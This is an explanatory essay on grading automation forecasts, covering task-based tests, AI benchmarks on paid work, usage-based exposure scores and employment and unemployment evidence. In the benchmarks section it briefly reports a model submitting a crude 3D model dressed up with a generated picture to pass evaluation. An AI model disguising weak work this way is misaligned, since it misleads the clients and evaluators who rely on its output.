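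Next, the grader should weight the tasks by the hours they take, because an accountant might spend thirty hours a week on reconciliations and one on filing. O*NET rates the importance and frequency of tasks but does not show how many hours they take. Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?* that no data source that represents all workers links their time to O*NET's tasks. The grader therefore has to estimate hours from the frequency ratings or ask people in the occupation, and should check whether different estimates would change the verdict.

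Last, the grader decides what share of a job machines must be able to do before the job counts as automatable. This choice can affect the grade more than the test results do.

### Eighty percent of the tasks and none of the jobs

An imaginary firm has 100 workers in three occupations, all working 40 hours a week. Each occupation has five tasks, and machines can do four of them, or 80 percent. The time spent on the fifth task differs greatly between occupations.

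| Occupation | Workers | Weekly hours on the task machines cannot do | Share of hours machines can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| Call handlers | 40 | 12 | 70% |
| Building inspectors | 20 | 28 | 30% |

Frey and Osborne's labellers asked whether machines could do all of an occupation's tasks. By that rule, none of the 100 jobs is automatable. If machines only need to do the work that fills 80 percent of a worker's hours, the 40 bookkeeping jobs count as automatable. At 50 percent, the call handling jobs also count, for a total of 80.

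These cut-offs might not matter to the firm. Machines can do 2,800 of its 4,000 weekly hours, which leaves 1,200 for people. If output stayed the same, 30 full-time workers could do the rest: four bookkeepers, 12 call handlers and 14 inspectors. The firm could cut 70 positions even though machines could not do all of any single job. Counting a job as automatable only when machines can do all of it can therefore badly understate how many workers an employer could do without.

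Human checking, by contrast, lowers the number of jobs machines could replace. Suppose that for every hour of work a machine takes over, somebody spends 15 minutes checking it. The checking adds 700 hours, so the firm can cut 52 positions instead of 70. If checking takes 20 minutes, it can cut only 46. Most forecasts leave out checking time, but here a five-minute difference determines whether machines could replace half of the firm's jobs.

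### Tests on paid work

Until recently a grader had to rely on opinions about what machines could do. Since 2025 researchers have tested AI on paid professional work, and two of these tests are large enough to be useful here.

OpenAI built the first, *GDPval* (2025). It chose the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and collected tasks from 44 of their best-paid knowledge occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar files. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field ranks a model's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which.

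The second is the Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's 240 projects came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, who supplied the original brief, the input files and the work the client had accepted. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, sound editing and data analysis. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good.

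| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Average time for a human professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Best model's score at launch in autumn 2025 | 47% | 2.5% |
| Score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The results in the last row don't give a single answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model matched or beat the human expert on about 85 percent of GDPval's tasks, but evaluators of the Remote Labor Index accepted its work on only about 6 percent of projects.

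The kind of work explains part of the difference between the two tests, since language models handle a spreadsheet more easily than a furnished floor plan. The instructions explain another part. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, which compared the tests soon after they appeared, pointed out that GDPval gives models detailed specifications, while freelancers' clients often leave things unsaid. The length of the work explains less than one might expect. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as the human completion time rises. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

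Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen fast. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. The Scale Labs leaderboard is now led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92 percent. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testing also changed. The first tests allowed $30 of computing per project. By July the allowance was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the testers had added a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise the first one's drafts. A grader can still use the scores, because the question is what the best available system can do, but these changes are a reason not to extrapolate from them.

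The median project had earned its freelancer $200, so even the $150 limit was below the human price for a typical job. But the automation rate leaves out the cost of finding out which of the AI's five deliverables is good. A client who bought from Opus 5.5 would have to inspect all five and still need a freelancer for the other four. GDPval's 85 percent has the same problem on a smaller scale, because an employer who does not know which 15 percent of the work is worse has to check everything.

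Checking whether an AI has done a task well takes skill. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25 percent. It also gave Claude Opus 4.8, another new model, more than double the score that human evaluators had given it. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to spot the trick. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but a grader who needs to know whether a figure has passed 50 percent should insist on human evaluators.

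Some published scores are no use for grading a forecast. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder. These are Elo ratings, which come from comparing competitors with one another, as in chess. They show which model is better, but a rating of 1866 cannot be converted into a share of tasks that machines can do.

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a perfect score on either test would not show that a model can do a whole job, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Much of a job consists of working out what the task is, asking the right colleague, and noticing that something promised months earlier has not happened. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, came closer to testing whole jobs by giving six models, including the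 strongest public ones, real work from Epoch AI, the small research institute where she works. None met the institute's standard for an employee. One institute is a narrow sample, but its standard is close to what most people would mean by replacing a worker.

### What people use AI for

Records of use are a different kind of evidence because they cover work that people actually brought to a machine. The best-known example comes from Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes how Tomlinson's team took 200,000 anonymous American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024 and matched them to the work activities in O*NET. The team gave each occupation an "AI applicability score" based on how much of the occupation's activity appears in the conversations, how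 often Copilot completes that activity, and how broad a part of it Copilot can handle.

For telemarketers those three figures are 0.66, 0.86 and 0.60, and the overall score is 0.40. For dishwashers they are 0.03, 0.95 and 0.30, and the overall score is 0.02. Copilot nearly always succeeds with the dishwashing work that people ask it about, hence the 0.95, but they ask about very little of that work, hence the 0.03. A grader who used completion rates alone would wrongly conclude that AI was better at dishwashers' work than at telemarketers' work.

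Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a similar measure, called "observed exposure", in March 2026. They started from earlier ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and weighted them by how often those tasks appear in conversations with Claude. Broady and colleagues cite this work for an estimate that nearly 75 percent of computer programming tasks are automatable. But the estimate draws on usage data and describes the work people already hand over, which may be more or less than the work machines could do unaided.

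AI usage may understate what AI can do because many people who could use AI do not. It may also overstate AI's abilities because people use chatbots for tasks that they then redo or correct. Yin and Ogut add that the users of any one product are unrepresentative of the workforce. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment but generate 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of those through its business channel. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but generate 0.7 percent of conversations.

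Yin and Ogut express this as a ratio. If *f*ₚ(*o*) is occupation *o*'s share of conversations on platform *p*, and *f*(*o*) is its share of employment, then

ψ = *f*ₚ(*o*) / *f*(*o*)

The ratio ψ is 1 when an occupation appears on the platform in proportion to its size. Among Claude's consumers, it is about 9 for computing occupations and about 0.08 for food preparation. A score built from conversation counts is roughly the occupation's true exposure multiplied by ψ, plus errors. Dividing the score by ψ removes the distortion between occupations but not within them, since programmers who use Claude may do different work from those who do not.

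Yin and Ogut modelled a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund. Ranking occupations by platform use sent 39 percent of the money to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking did not identify as exposed. They add that usage logs mostly capture AI helping people who still have their jobs. If a firm replaces its telemarketers with software, those telemarketers disappear from the logs.

Usage data can support the claim that machines do part of an occupation's work, but they are poor evidence of how much machines could do, and they cannot show that a job is safe.

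### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks in 2026

Frey and Osborne expected three kinds of work to resist automation for a decade or two after 2013: creative work, social work, and perceiving and handling irregular objects. Broady and colleagues argue that technology has since lowered or removed all three barriers. Their evidence is much stronger for some barriers than for others.

Creative work has changed the most. In a 2024 study, people rated jokes from ChatGPT 3.5, by now a very old model, as at least as funny as jokes written by people. The Remote Labor Index provides better evidence, because it uses projects that clients had paid people to do. Even in 2025, the few projects that AI completed were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports. Frey and Osborne had given writers a probability of computerisation of about 0.04 and graphic designers about 0.08. Those probabilities referred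 to machines doing the whole job, so they aren't proved wrong by an AI that can produce one acceptable freelance project in five. But the reasoning behind them is weaker, because machines now produce some of the original work that was supposed to keep these occupations safe.

Social skill has become a weaker barrier to automation in written work. Broady and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, against about 56 percent for people. But answering written questions about feelings is a small part of a nurse's or a negotiator's work. Another study they cite found ChatGPT's answers to medical questions more neutral than people's, with fewer words of hope and reassurance. The large tests of paid work add little evidence on social skills, because the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve direct contact with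 clients. Copilot's high scores for sales and customer service suggest that at least part of this work is exposed to AI.

Broady and colleagues say that Frey and Osborne classified many of the occupations now exposed to AI as relatively safe. That is true of writers, but Frey and Osborne put telemarketers, proofreaders, technical writers and one broad category of sales representatives in the high-risk group. Their model was wrong about creative and social work less often than a summary of its three bottlenecks to automation suggests.

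The evidence on physical work consists mainly of demonstrations. Broady and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that plays badminton and a humanoid, Atlas, that recovers when it drops something, without separate training for each task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations. Playing badminton does not show that a robot can clean hotel rooms as quickly and cheaply as a human cleaner. Driverless taxis are better evidence because they carry paying passengers in several American cities, but driving was already on Frey and Osborne's list of automatable work.

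Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the best new model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, but added that in most actual jobs using a computer is only one task among many. A claim about half of all jobs therefore can't be graded on computer tasks alone. Frey and Osborne, for example, gave roofers a 0.90 probability of computerisation, while roofers' Copilot applicability score is 0.01. A grader who tested only language models would wrongly count the roofer prediction as failed, because Frey and Osborne meant any computer-controlled equipment, including robots.

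### When the measures disagree

Testing machines on every task of every occupation would be very expensive, so economists usually estimate exposure with an index. Schaal describes the most influential method, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced in a study of GPT-4. People and GPT-4 itself judged whether the technology could halve the time needed for each of more than 19,000 O*NET tasks, a much weaker condition than doing the task without a person. The researchers concluded that AI would affect about 80 percent of American workers to some degree, and that about 19 percent could see at least half of their tasks affected.

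Other economists have built indices from patents, expert ratings and theory, and the results do not agree well. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Michael Webb's index, which compares job descriptions with the text of AI patents, and an index by Edward Felten and colleagues, which starts from AI's progress on benchmarks. (A correlation of 1 means that two indices move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Schaal also found that indices from before the era of language models are not positively related to his own.

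Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three indices across 773 occupations and found almost no correlation between Webb's and Felten's (0.03), but a strong one between Felten's and Eloundou's (0.86). Rai's explanation is that the latter two both follow a simple measure of how much thinking an occupation involves, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.70. Their agreement may therefore show only that both rate desk jobs as exposed and manual jobs as not. That is probably a sensible first guess for language models, but it gives a grader little information about how much of a desk job AI can do.

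When an AI model rates the tasks, the ratings also depend on which model is used, as Yin and Ogut note. A forecast of "half" could therefore pass under one model's ratings and fail under another's.

Schaal's results seem to suggest the opposite. He used different instructions from Eloundou's and still got a correlation of 0.72 with her index, and the reasoning models he compared had correlations above 0.8 with one another. Both findings can be true. Suppose one model rates every occupation exactly 0.2 higher than another does. Their scores have a correlation of 1, yet every occupation that the stricter model puts between 0.3 and 0.5 is above a cut-off of 0.5 in the generous model's ratings. If many occupations lie in that range, the share at high exposure changes greatly while the ranking stays the same. AI raters may be fairly reliable about which jobs are more exposed and still be useless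 for deciding whether the total has reached half.

Defenders of task grading can reply that this is a criticism of shortcuts. The indices disagree largely because they measure different events, such as a patent that resembles a task, a task that takes half as long, or a conversation that touches on it. A grader who fixes one event in advance removes that source of variation. Evaluations by people who do the work, like those that Mertens and colleagues collected, avoid the problem of an AI judging AI. They also cost much more, and the grader must still choose a pass rate and cut-off. A careful grader would publish the result under several choices, and would call the claim undecidable if reasonable choices led to opposite verdicts.

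Grading by tasks cannot settle forecasts about employment. An occupation can score high on every automation index and still grow, so this method could count a forecast of mass unemployment as correct even if employment had not fallen. Defenders of the method accept this because they use it only to grade claims about what machines can do.

### The restaurant without waiters

A single demonstration can also be mistaken for proof. In 2018, for example, Osborne and Frey cited the quinoa restaurant chain Eatsa in support of their model's prediction about waiters. Customers ordered on a tablet and collected their bowls from small glass-fronted compartments, while kitchen staff worked out of sight. The first branch opened in San Francisco in 2015. By the time Osborne and Frey cited the chain, it had closed all but two of its restaurants. By 2019 it had closed those too and become Brightloom, a software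 company that sold ordering technology to other restaurants.

Eatsa's failure does not show that machines cannot do a waiter's work, because restaurants with waiters often fail too. Its machines did only part of that work. They took the order and the payment, but no machine carried food to the table, answered for a late dish or noticed that a customer needed help. Customers fetched their own meals, and the restaurant did without the rest. Restaurants had worked this way long before AI. Horn & Hardart opened one in Philadelphia in 1902 where customers put coins in a slot and took their food from behind little glass doors, and it went on to run dozens of these "automats". Eatsa's ability to operate without waiters therefore does not show that computers can do a waiter's work.

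Osborne and Frey argued that employers redesign work to suit the machine, as farmers did with the tractor. By that reasoning, a restaurant that abolishes table service has done away with its waiters as surely as one that buys robots to carry plates. This is a good argument for testing whole businesses as well as separate tasks, but it requires more evidence, because the grader has to know whether diners would accept the redesigned service and for how many of the meals that waiters serve. Success at a lunch counter for office workers in a hurry is weak evidence about a family's Saturday dinner. A fair rule would count a demonstration only for the kind of restaurant, the price and the tasks it covered, and would require similar evidence from enough other kinds of restaurant to account for most waiters' hours.

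## Grading by occupations: did the jobs marked high-risk shrink?

Counting waiters is easier than testing whether machines can do their work. Employers regularly report how many waiters they employ, so a grader can wait several years and compare employment growth in the jobs marked vulnerable with growth in the jobs marked safe.

Frey and Osborne never forecast employment, so a telemarketing workforce that failed to shrink by 99 percent would not prove them wrong. Coelli and Borland accepted this and tested only whether Frey and Osborne's probability estimates were related to how fast occupations grew relative to one another. If machines can do all of one job and hardly any of another, some employers will buy the machines, and employment in the first job should on average grow more slowly. A forecast of automation potential must at least predict this difference in growth to help someone decide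 which workers to retrain.

Even this test can mislead when applied to a single occupation. Automating part of a warehouse may lower prices and increase online shopping so much that warehouses hire more people. A grader therefore needs to check many occupations, so that such cases may average out.

### Ranking and size

Forecasters distinguish between discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a forecast separates cases where something happens from cases where it doesn't. Calibration is how well the stated amounts or probabilities match what happens. A forecast can be good on one measure and bad on the other.

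Suppose a forecaster gives ten occupations a 0.9 probability of losing half their jobs within a decade and gives ten others a probability of 0.1. Ten years later, three of the first ten have lost half their jobs and none of the others have. Her ranking was useful, since all three came from the group she rated high-risk. Her AUC, the measure Frey and Osborne used to test their classifier, is 0.79. But only 30 percent of the occupations she put at 0.9 lost half their jobs, and her average Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have gotten by answering 0.5 every time.

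Employment figures can test whether the Oxford probabilities rank occupations correctly by risk, but not whether the probabilities are calibrated, because no particular growth rate corresponds to a 0.9 probability of being automatable. The tests below therefore examine the ranking and set aside the 47 percent headline.

### Problems with comparing growth rates

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adopted revised lists of occupations in 2010 and 2019. Michael Handel, who studied vulnerable occupations for the BLS in 2022, could follow only 669 occupations consistently from 1999 to 2018, although the 2000 classification had 821. Some of the decline in "computer programmers" probably came from employers starting to call the same people "software developers".

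Switching between data sources can cause larger errors than a revision. The bureau's projections database listed about 1.5 million maids and housekeepers in 2008, while its employer survey showed 888,000 in 2009. Joining the two series would produce a 41 percent drop in one year, mainly because the employer survey leaves out the self-employed.

The result also depends on how occupations are weighted. In the 21 countries that the OECD studied, employment grew by an average of 12 percent between 2012 and 2019 if every occupation group counts equally, but by 8.4 percent if groups are weighted by size. An unweighted average is suitable for testing whether the forecaster could tell occupations apart. Someone who cares about workers should weight by employment, because otherwise a few thousand people working as models count as much as nearly three million customer service representatives.

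Finally, occupations grow or shrink for reasons other than automation. Ageing populations need more nurses, and the pandemic closed restaurants. Researchers deal with this by adding control variables to the regression, but a control can also remove part of the effect of automation they are trying to measure.

### Frey and Osborne's ranking from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland matched 701 of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations to employment counts for 2013 and 2018, leaving out only hunters and trappers, for whom the bureau reports no figures. They weighted each occupation by its 2013 employment. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the occupations above the high-risk threshold and by 10.9 percent in those below it. The high-risk occupations grew more slowly, as predicted, but the gap is small, and chance alone would produce one this large about one time in seven if the threshold had no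 connection with growth.

The full probabilities worked better than the threshold. As the probability of automation rises from 0 to 1, predicted growth falls from 13.0 to 6.4 percent, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large (*p* = 0.006). But the probabilities explain only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations, a correlation of about −0.15.

Coelli and Borland then checked whether the probabilities added anything to what economists already knew. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had classified work as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, which gives four categories of occupation. Office and sales jobs, for example, count as routine cognitive work. A related measure, the routine task intensity index, gives each occupation a single score.

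| Regression includes | Change in growth when probability rises from 0 to 1 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability only | −6.6 points | 2.4% |
| The four categories only | n/a | 8.2% |
| Probability and the four categories | −2.7 points | 8.4% |
| Routine index only | n/a | 5.3% |
| Probability and routine index | −1.6 points | 5.4% |

When the regression includes either measure of routine work, the effect of the automation probability shrinks until it is indistinguishable from zero. Employment in routine cognitive occupations grew by about 1 percent, while the other three categories grew by 11 or 12 percent. The results for 2010 to 2018 are similar.

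The Oxford score's predictive power faded after controlling for the older job categories because the two overlap heavily. Of the workers in routine cognitive jobs, 81 percent were in occupations that Frey and Osborne classed as high risk, compared with only 12 percent of those in non-routine cognitive jobs. This overlap does not show that their ranking was wrong. But they had argued that existing frameworks could not explain the effects of technology beyond routine tasks, so their more complex method should have improved the prediction, and it did not do so between 2013 and 2018.

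Part of the trouble may lie in the labels, because the published probabilities of automation rise with the dexterity a job requires, while Frey and Osborne's theory treats dexterity as a bottleneck to automation. Coelli and Borland found that employment grew about 6 points less in the third of jobs that needed the least perception and manipulation than in the middle third, as the theory implies. Growth was also lower in the most demanding third than in the middle third, but that difference was not reliable. This modestly supports the idea that the theory was better than the 70 hand-made labels.

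Frey and Osborne's ranking failed for one large occupation, personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life. It put the aides at high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. Without them, employment in high-risk jobs would have grown about 6 percent instead of 7.4.

### The OECD's test in 21 countries

The OECD economists Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez tested the estimates behind the 14 percent figure. They compared the share of jobs at high risk in 2012 in each of 38 broad occupation groups with the group's employment growth up to 2019. The shares ranged from 1 percent for chief executives and senior officials to 50 percent for food preparation assistants. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of the groups and 18 percent in the safer half.

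The OECD called its estimates "good predictors" of employment growth by occupation. The gap in growth is much wider than in the American study, but the comparison is cruder because it weights every group equally and doesn't control for routine work.

The ranking also has some large misses. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk but were the second-fastest growing group, behind information technology professionals. Assemblers, third in the risk ranking, grew faster than average. Six groups shrank, including clerical support workers (the largest fall, 13.5 percent), printing and handicraft workers, and metal and machinery workers. The OECD described all six as high-risk, but one of them, sales workers, ranked twentieth of 38, in the safer half.

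Education could also explain the gap. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. Over the next seven years, the share of people with little education in the working-age population fell by about 4 percentage points. Employers may have filled fewer of the riskier jobs partly because fewer people were available to take them, which would produce the same 6 and 18 percent without automation.

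Georgieff and Milanez did find one sign of disruption that would not show up in a head count. For every 10 points of extra risk, workers' age-adjusted time with their employer fell by the equivalent of about a month over the seven years. But countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, even after the economists allowed for differences in wealth, taxes and labour market rules.

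### The BLS as a rival forecaster

A grader can judge a forecast better by comparing it with another one. The BLS has long published ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations, based on how much it expects each industry to grow and the mix of workers each industry employs. Frey and Osborne argued that these projections lag behind technology.

Handel collected 27 occupations that widely read works on automation had cited as vulnerable. As a group they grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, slightly faster than total employment, which grew by 6.6 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected 7.8 percent for the group, which was close because large errors for individual occupations cancelled out. It expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 2.9 percent, but the number fell by 41.3 percent. It expected the number of freight and stock labourers to fall by 0.8 percent,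 but the number rose by 27.5 percent.

Nine of Handel's occupations with usable figures also appear, with their Oxford probabilities, in the study by Broady and colleagues at the Chicago Fed. That makes a small contest possible:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | +3.1% | −2.7% |
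| Industrial truck operators | 0.93 | +2.7% | +0.8% |
| Maids and housekeepers | 0.69 | +5.7% | −0.3% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | 0.61 | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Personal financial advisors | 0.58 | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Journalists | 0.07 | −6.3% | −28.3% |

The bureau ranked these nine occupations much better than Frey and Osborne did. The rank correlation between its projections and the outcomes is 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The correlation for Frey and Osborne's probabilities, counting a high probability as a forecast of low growth, is only 0.42, mostly because of journalists. The bureau's projections were poorly calibrated despite their good discrimination, because the changes it projected were far too small and it expected growth in three of the five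 occupations that shrank. Frey and Osborne also had the advantage of publishing in 2013, halfway through the decade.

Nine occupations are far too few to decide which forecaster is better, and they make the BLS look more accurate than it was overall. Across its full list, the BLS correctly projected which occupations would outgrow the economy only 52 percent of the time for 2008 to 2018 and 57 percent for 2006 to 2016. Both periods included a severe recession that the projections did not fully anticipate, but a recession should distort total employment more than the ranking of occupations by growth.

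Other published accuracy figures look better. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2004 to 2014 found that the bureau correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink 82 percent of the time. For 2014 to 2024, BLS reports 86 percent, but for groups of occupations. These percentages are hard to compare with a coin toss because occupations grow more often than they shrink. Of the 669 occupations that Handel tracked from 1999 to 2018, 58 percent grew, so always predicting growth would have been right that often.

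The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compares its projections with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. It also calculates a dissimilarity index, the percentage of workers in the projection who would have to change occupations to match the actual distribution. If the bureau projected that 60 percent of workers would be in one occupation and 40 percent in another, and each ended with half, the index would be 10 percent. Automation forecasters could use both methods. A risk score that predicts the job mix no better than the naive model has no value as a forecast of that mix.

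Cleveland Fed (2026) checked the projections at a finer level, for occupations within individual states from 2014 to 2024. National projections had a correlation of 0.23 with actual growth, and state governments' projections 0.27. Extending each occupation's 2009–2014 trend was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.04. All three methods had large average errors. These results make the Oxford probabilities' correlation of −0.15 look less weak, since growth in single occupations is hard to forecast even for specialists who update their work regularly.

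### The Chicago Fed's test from 2019 to 2024

Broady and colleagues extended the comparison into the years of generative AI. They started in 2019 because they would have lost many matches under the new classification if they had started earlier. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in occupations that Frey and Osborne had marked high-risk and by 6 percent in those marked moderate, and rose by 8 percent in those marked low-risk.

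These averages are fragile because of how the occupations were chosen. The economists took them from two lists published by Tomlinson's team at Microsoft, one of the 40 occupations where Copilot was most applicable and one of the 40 where it was least applicable. Seventy of these had Oxford probabilities. The sample therefore includes pile driver operators, embalmers and political scientists but no registered nurses, schoolteachers or software developers. At least half of the 16 low-risk occupations are university teachers, social scientists and people who write for a living.

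Each occupation also counts equally in these averages, whatever its size. Models, a tiny occupation with an Oxford probability of 0.98, grew by 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk average falls from −3 to −6 percent, the same as the moderate group's average. Prosthodontists, also a tiny occupation, grew by 55 percent, which raises the low-risk average.

| Oxford risk group | Occupations | Average change | Median change | Share that shrank |
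|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 58% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 61% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 50% |

The low-risk group is still ahead when the groups are compared by median, which a single unusual occupation can't move far, but its lead over the high-risk group shrinks from 11 points to 4. Among the 70 occupations, telemarketers had the largest fall and models had the largest rise, and Frey and Osborne had given both a probability of automation of 0.98 or higher.

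### Newer exposure scores and payrolls to 2025

The labour economist Gad Levanon (2026) came closest to finding a break in the trend, using more recent payrolls. He took the bureau's employer survey and compared yearly job growth in 2015–19 with growth in 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic years. For each occupation, he subtracted the growth expected from the industries that employ it, so bookkeeping does not count as declining just because those industries are. He reported growth relative to the average job.

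On this measure, customer service representatives went from growing by 3.2 percent a year to shrinking by 4.2 percent, and information and record clerks went from growing by 0.8 percent to shrinking by 4.4 percent. Over the same period, annual growth rose from 1.6 to 2.9 percent for engineers and from 2.0 to 4.1 percent for life scientists. Some other professions shrank, however, including graphic designers and translators, whose work generative AI can partly do.

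Levanon then compared two of the best-known AI exposure scores with growth in 29 groups of white-collar occupations. If a high score meant that a job was likely to disappear, the correlation would be clearly negative, but it was +0.28 for the index by Edward Felten and colleagues and +0.05 for the one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. He concluded that both indexes had picked out the wrong jobs.

With only 29 groups, however, a correlation of +0.28 could easily arise by chance. The true value might lie anywhere between about −0.1 and +0.6, which is enough to reject a strong negative relationship but not to establish a positive one. Levanon also tested only desk jobs, while both scores are better at separating desk jobs from manual ones. And Eloundou's team had said that a high score may mean AI will help a worker rather than replace her.

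Levanon proposes a different dividing line, codifiability, which is how fully an employer can turn a job into a process that someone else can specify and check. He denies that this is just the old distinction between routine and non-routine work, and gives the reasonable example of translators, whose work is skilled and varied but easy to specify. Yet the largest falls he reports are among clerks and customer service staff, whom economists had classed as routine cognitive workers for twenty years. He also admits that he explained why secretaries held up only after seeing the numbers. His forecast for three occupations that were still growing or flat will be a better test. He expects claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists to start declining within two or three years. The Oxford group had labelled the first two as automatable in 2013.

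He is cautious about causes because his method cannot separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring or older software, and rising interest rates hurt lending jobs in the same years. One reader objected that companies had hired too many office staff between 2020 and 2022 and would have cut them anyway.

#### Why the newer scores often point the wrong way

Other studies have also found, as Levanon did, that occupations highly exposed to AI have often grown. In Broady and colleagues' data, total employment rose by 4 percent from 2019 to 2024 in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by 1 percent in those where it was least applicable. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) had nine language models rate British occupations. Occupations that ranked high on exposure in 2017 tended to gain employment share afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 86 occupations.

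Most of that British growth came before companies could use language models. Educated office work, which the scores rate as exposed, was already expanding. A test of AI's effect since 2022 therefore has to compare the growth of exposed occupations with their earlier growth, and the result depends on which earlier years are included. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) shows this using American data. Exposed occupations gained jobs in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online. The estimated effect on employment after 2022 is negative with those years included, but without them it is 0.042 with a standard error of 0.114, which is indistinguishable from zero.

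The choice of score matters as much as the choice of years. Yin and Ogut kept the same regression, workers and outcome, and changed only the chatbot platform that supplied the usage data. The estimated effect on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9 across platforms. Switching from Claude's consumer conversations to those from its business channel reversed the sign of the estimate.

The largest negative estimate comes from Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They rated occupations against successive stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to autonomous agents, and compared the turn of 2022–23 with the turn of 2024–25. According to the review *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), their 2025 results associate each 10-point increase in exposure with employment 5.6 to 8.5 points lower. They revised the paper in November 2026. Taken literally,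 the 2025 figures imply that employment in two occupations 40 points apart in exposure would diverge by 22 to 34 points in two years. Levanon found a gap of about 20 points over two years between information clerks and operations managers, one of the widest he reports. The 2025 estimate is probably too large to hold across all occupations, although its direction fits the decline in clerical work.

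Sometimes researchers test a score against another forecast instead of an outcome. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's economists compared their measure of observed exposure with the bureau's projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure. Yin and Ogut found that 45 percent of this association disappeared once they corrected for who uses Claude. Even the full association would show only that two forecasts made at about the same time agree.

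### Evidence from unemployment claims

All these tests count how many people hold a job, and an occupation can grow while many of its workers lose theirs. If a bank dismisses 100 clerks and hires 110 people with different skills under the same title, employment rises by 10. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, argued that studies of employment had been looking in the wrong place for this reason. They collected monthly unemployment benefit records from every US state for 2010 to 2020, broken down by the claimant's last occupation, and calculated

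unemployment risk = claimants ÷ (claimants + employed workers)

for each major occupation group, state and month. This risk turned out to have little connection with an occupation's share of employment; the correlation was −0.13. In Nebraska, computer and mathematical workers' share of employment and their risk of unemployment rose together.

The individual scores also explained little of the variation in unemployment risk. Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 percent, and the best, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 percent. A dozen scores combined explained about 30 percent. Frank and colleagues' baseline model, which used education, skills, state, year and season, explained 57.4 percent. Adding the scores raised this to 75.5 percent. Frank and colleagues interpreted the extra 18 percentage points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

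This is the best evidence that exposure scores contain information about job loss that employment counts miss, but the 18 points probably overstate it. The data record occupation only by major group, and there are about two dozen groups, so a dozen occupation scores together can nearly identify each one. The model may then have learned that construction workers claim benefits more often than managers, which was true long before machine learning. Testing it on held-out observations would not reveal this if the same groups also appeared in the training data.

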